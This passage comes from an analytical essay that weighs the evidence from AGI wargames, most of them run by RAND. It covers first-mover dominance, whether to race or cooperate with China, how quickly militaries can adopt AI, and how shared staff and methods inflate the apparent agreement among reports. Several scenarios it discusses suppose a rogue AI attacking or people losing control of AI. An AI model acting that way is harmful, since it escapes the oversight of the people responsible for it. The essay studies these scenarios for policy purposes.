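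Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found that early leads faded in some and grew into lasting dominance in others. Wide use and reinvestment could produce dominance even without an intelligence explosion. The follower had a better chance of preventing dominance if it acted while the gap was small. But the model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor and that people can keep it under control. It also concerns economic dominance, which would not necessarily let a country defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

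### Falling behind or losing control

Players' attitudes toward China depended heavily on the threat in the scenario. In Cyber Surprise, the dangerous AI appeared to be China's. Many players favored aggressive countermeasures such as sabotaging it, and some suggested trying to acquire it through intelligence operations. In Robot Insurgency, every group wanted to cooperate with China once players learned that the attacker was a rogue AI. The number of reports that favor cooperation therefore partly reflects how often organizers chose a rogue AI as the enemy.

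Two Moonshots is a better test because players could worry about AI safety and about falling behind China at the same time. They split according to which concern they gave more weight.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitated the Intelligence Rising games, write that over four years they became more worried about war and more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. But games they designed themselves are weak evidence of how such an agreement would work.

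Racing and negotiating are partly compatible. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. It expects policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination indefinitely. The harder disagreement is about how much of a lead to give up for safety, which a report that only recommends "dialogue" doesn't answer.

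### Can armed forces absorb AI quickly?

The exercises provide very little evidence on this question. RAND usually sets its crises so soon that armed forces would have almost no time to reorganize. Its game Tsunami would suit the question better because it explores how national leaders integrate AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

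The US Army has also held exercises, though not about AGI. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army press release on EIN Presswire, describes a half-day event at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026. Fourteen executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI considered a crisis in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army wanted existing tools that it could pilot within 30 to 90 days and field soon afterward.

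That would be very fast for an army, but a pilot is a small trial. Participants also had to consider mismatched networks, old systems and uneven modernization, which defense analysts expect to slow wider use. The head of Army Cyber Command took away 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product. The executives' companies sell such tools, so their enthusiasm would be poor evidence that the Army can use them quickly.

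### Do the splits follow profession?

Officials and analysts appear to agree on preparation. Smith and colleagues report that the four Robot Insurgency groups, which ranged from all officials to almost all analysts, asked for much the same capabilities. This may not hold for officials who rarely deal with AI.

The papers by Kreps and colleagues do not divide neatly by profession on nuclear deterrence. Mueller, a political scientist, and Brundage, an AI policy researcher, both worry that a country might attack because of what it believes about a rival's AI. In RAND's 2017 nuclear workshops, a subgroup of mostly nuclear specialists expected more of AI than a subgroup that included a prominent AI expert.

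The split over China may cut across professions, with military officers and programmers each divided between fear of losing control of AI and fear of Chinese dominance. But Predd and colleagues do not compare professions in their main findings on Two Moonshots. On how long a lead would last and how fast militaries will adopt AI, no exercise in the table breaks down its main findings by profession.

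### Ten reports are not ten confirmations

Seven of the eleven entries in the table come from RAND or its European branch and use the same Day After method. The other four also have some connection to RAND. For example, RAND experts attended the Capitol forum, and the Ottawa workshop's report cites RAND researchers.

Some people also worked on more than one of these publications. Smith and Chessen worked on both Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, and Predd worked on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency and helped edit the volume on the AGI race. Smith and colleagues note that the RAND reports share some text. Both their report and the one by Shenk and colleagues say that players' advice "consistently hinged on the judgments" they made about key issues. The two reports may be describing similar discussions, but the shared wording adds no evidence.

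The total number of games is uncertain. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift cover 26 games, and those on economic impacts and Societal Warfare add 33. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. These add up to 102, but some games may be counted twice. The loss-of-control report includes Cyber Surprise, which has its own report, and Business and Civil Society, which is also in the economic report. It also includes a European energy scenario, played during a period that overlaps with the one in the European report.

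A formula from statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose *n* reports estimate the same thing with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two reports' errors is *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent reports:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.5, ten reports provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 102 provide about as much as 2. Nobody has measured *r* for these exercises, but shared staff, methods, donors and participants tend to raise it. One exercise run by a skeptical organizer with different participants could add more information than dozens more sessions at RAND.

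The best reason to take the agreement seriously is that participants disagreed on other questions. Similar participants, following the same method for the same organizer, supported technical assessment but split over first-mover advantage and China. If the organizers had gathered like-minded people or pushed them toward consensus, there would probably be more agreement on those questions too, especially as many donors worry about extreme risks from AI. RAND also paid for the economic and Societal Warfare reports from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts, so donations earmarked for AGI research cannot easily explain why their advice is so similar.

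Many of the shared recommendations also address current weaknesses, such as the shortage of people in government who can test an advanced model. European officials raised this concern with Shamir and colleagues in a scenario that did not depend on AGI, although the script encouraged the concern. Analysts who didn't take part in these games have reached similar conclusions. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but still wants the United States to be able to track progress toward it.

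The evidence is much weaker on how much governments should spend. Players in a two-hour game can ask for a testing office, backup power and a new communications network without giving anything up. They might agree less if the money had to come from the shipbuilding budget.
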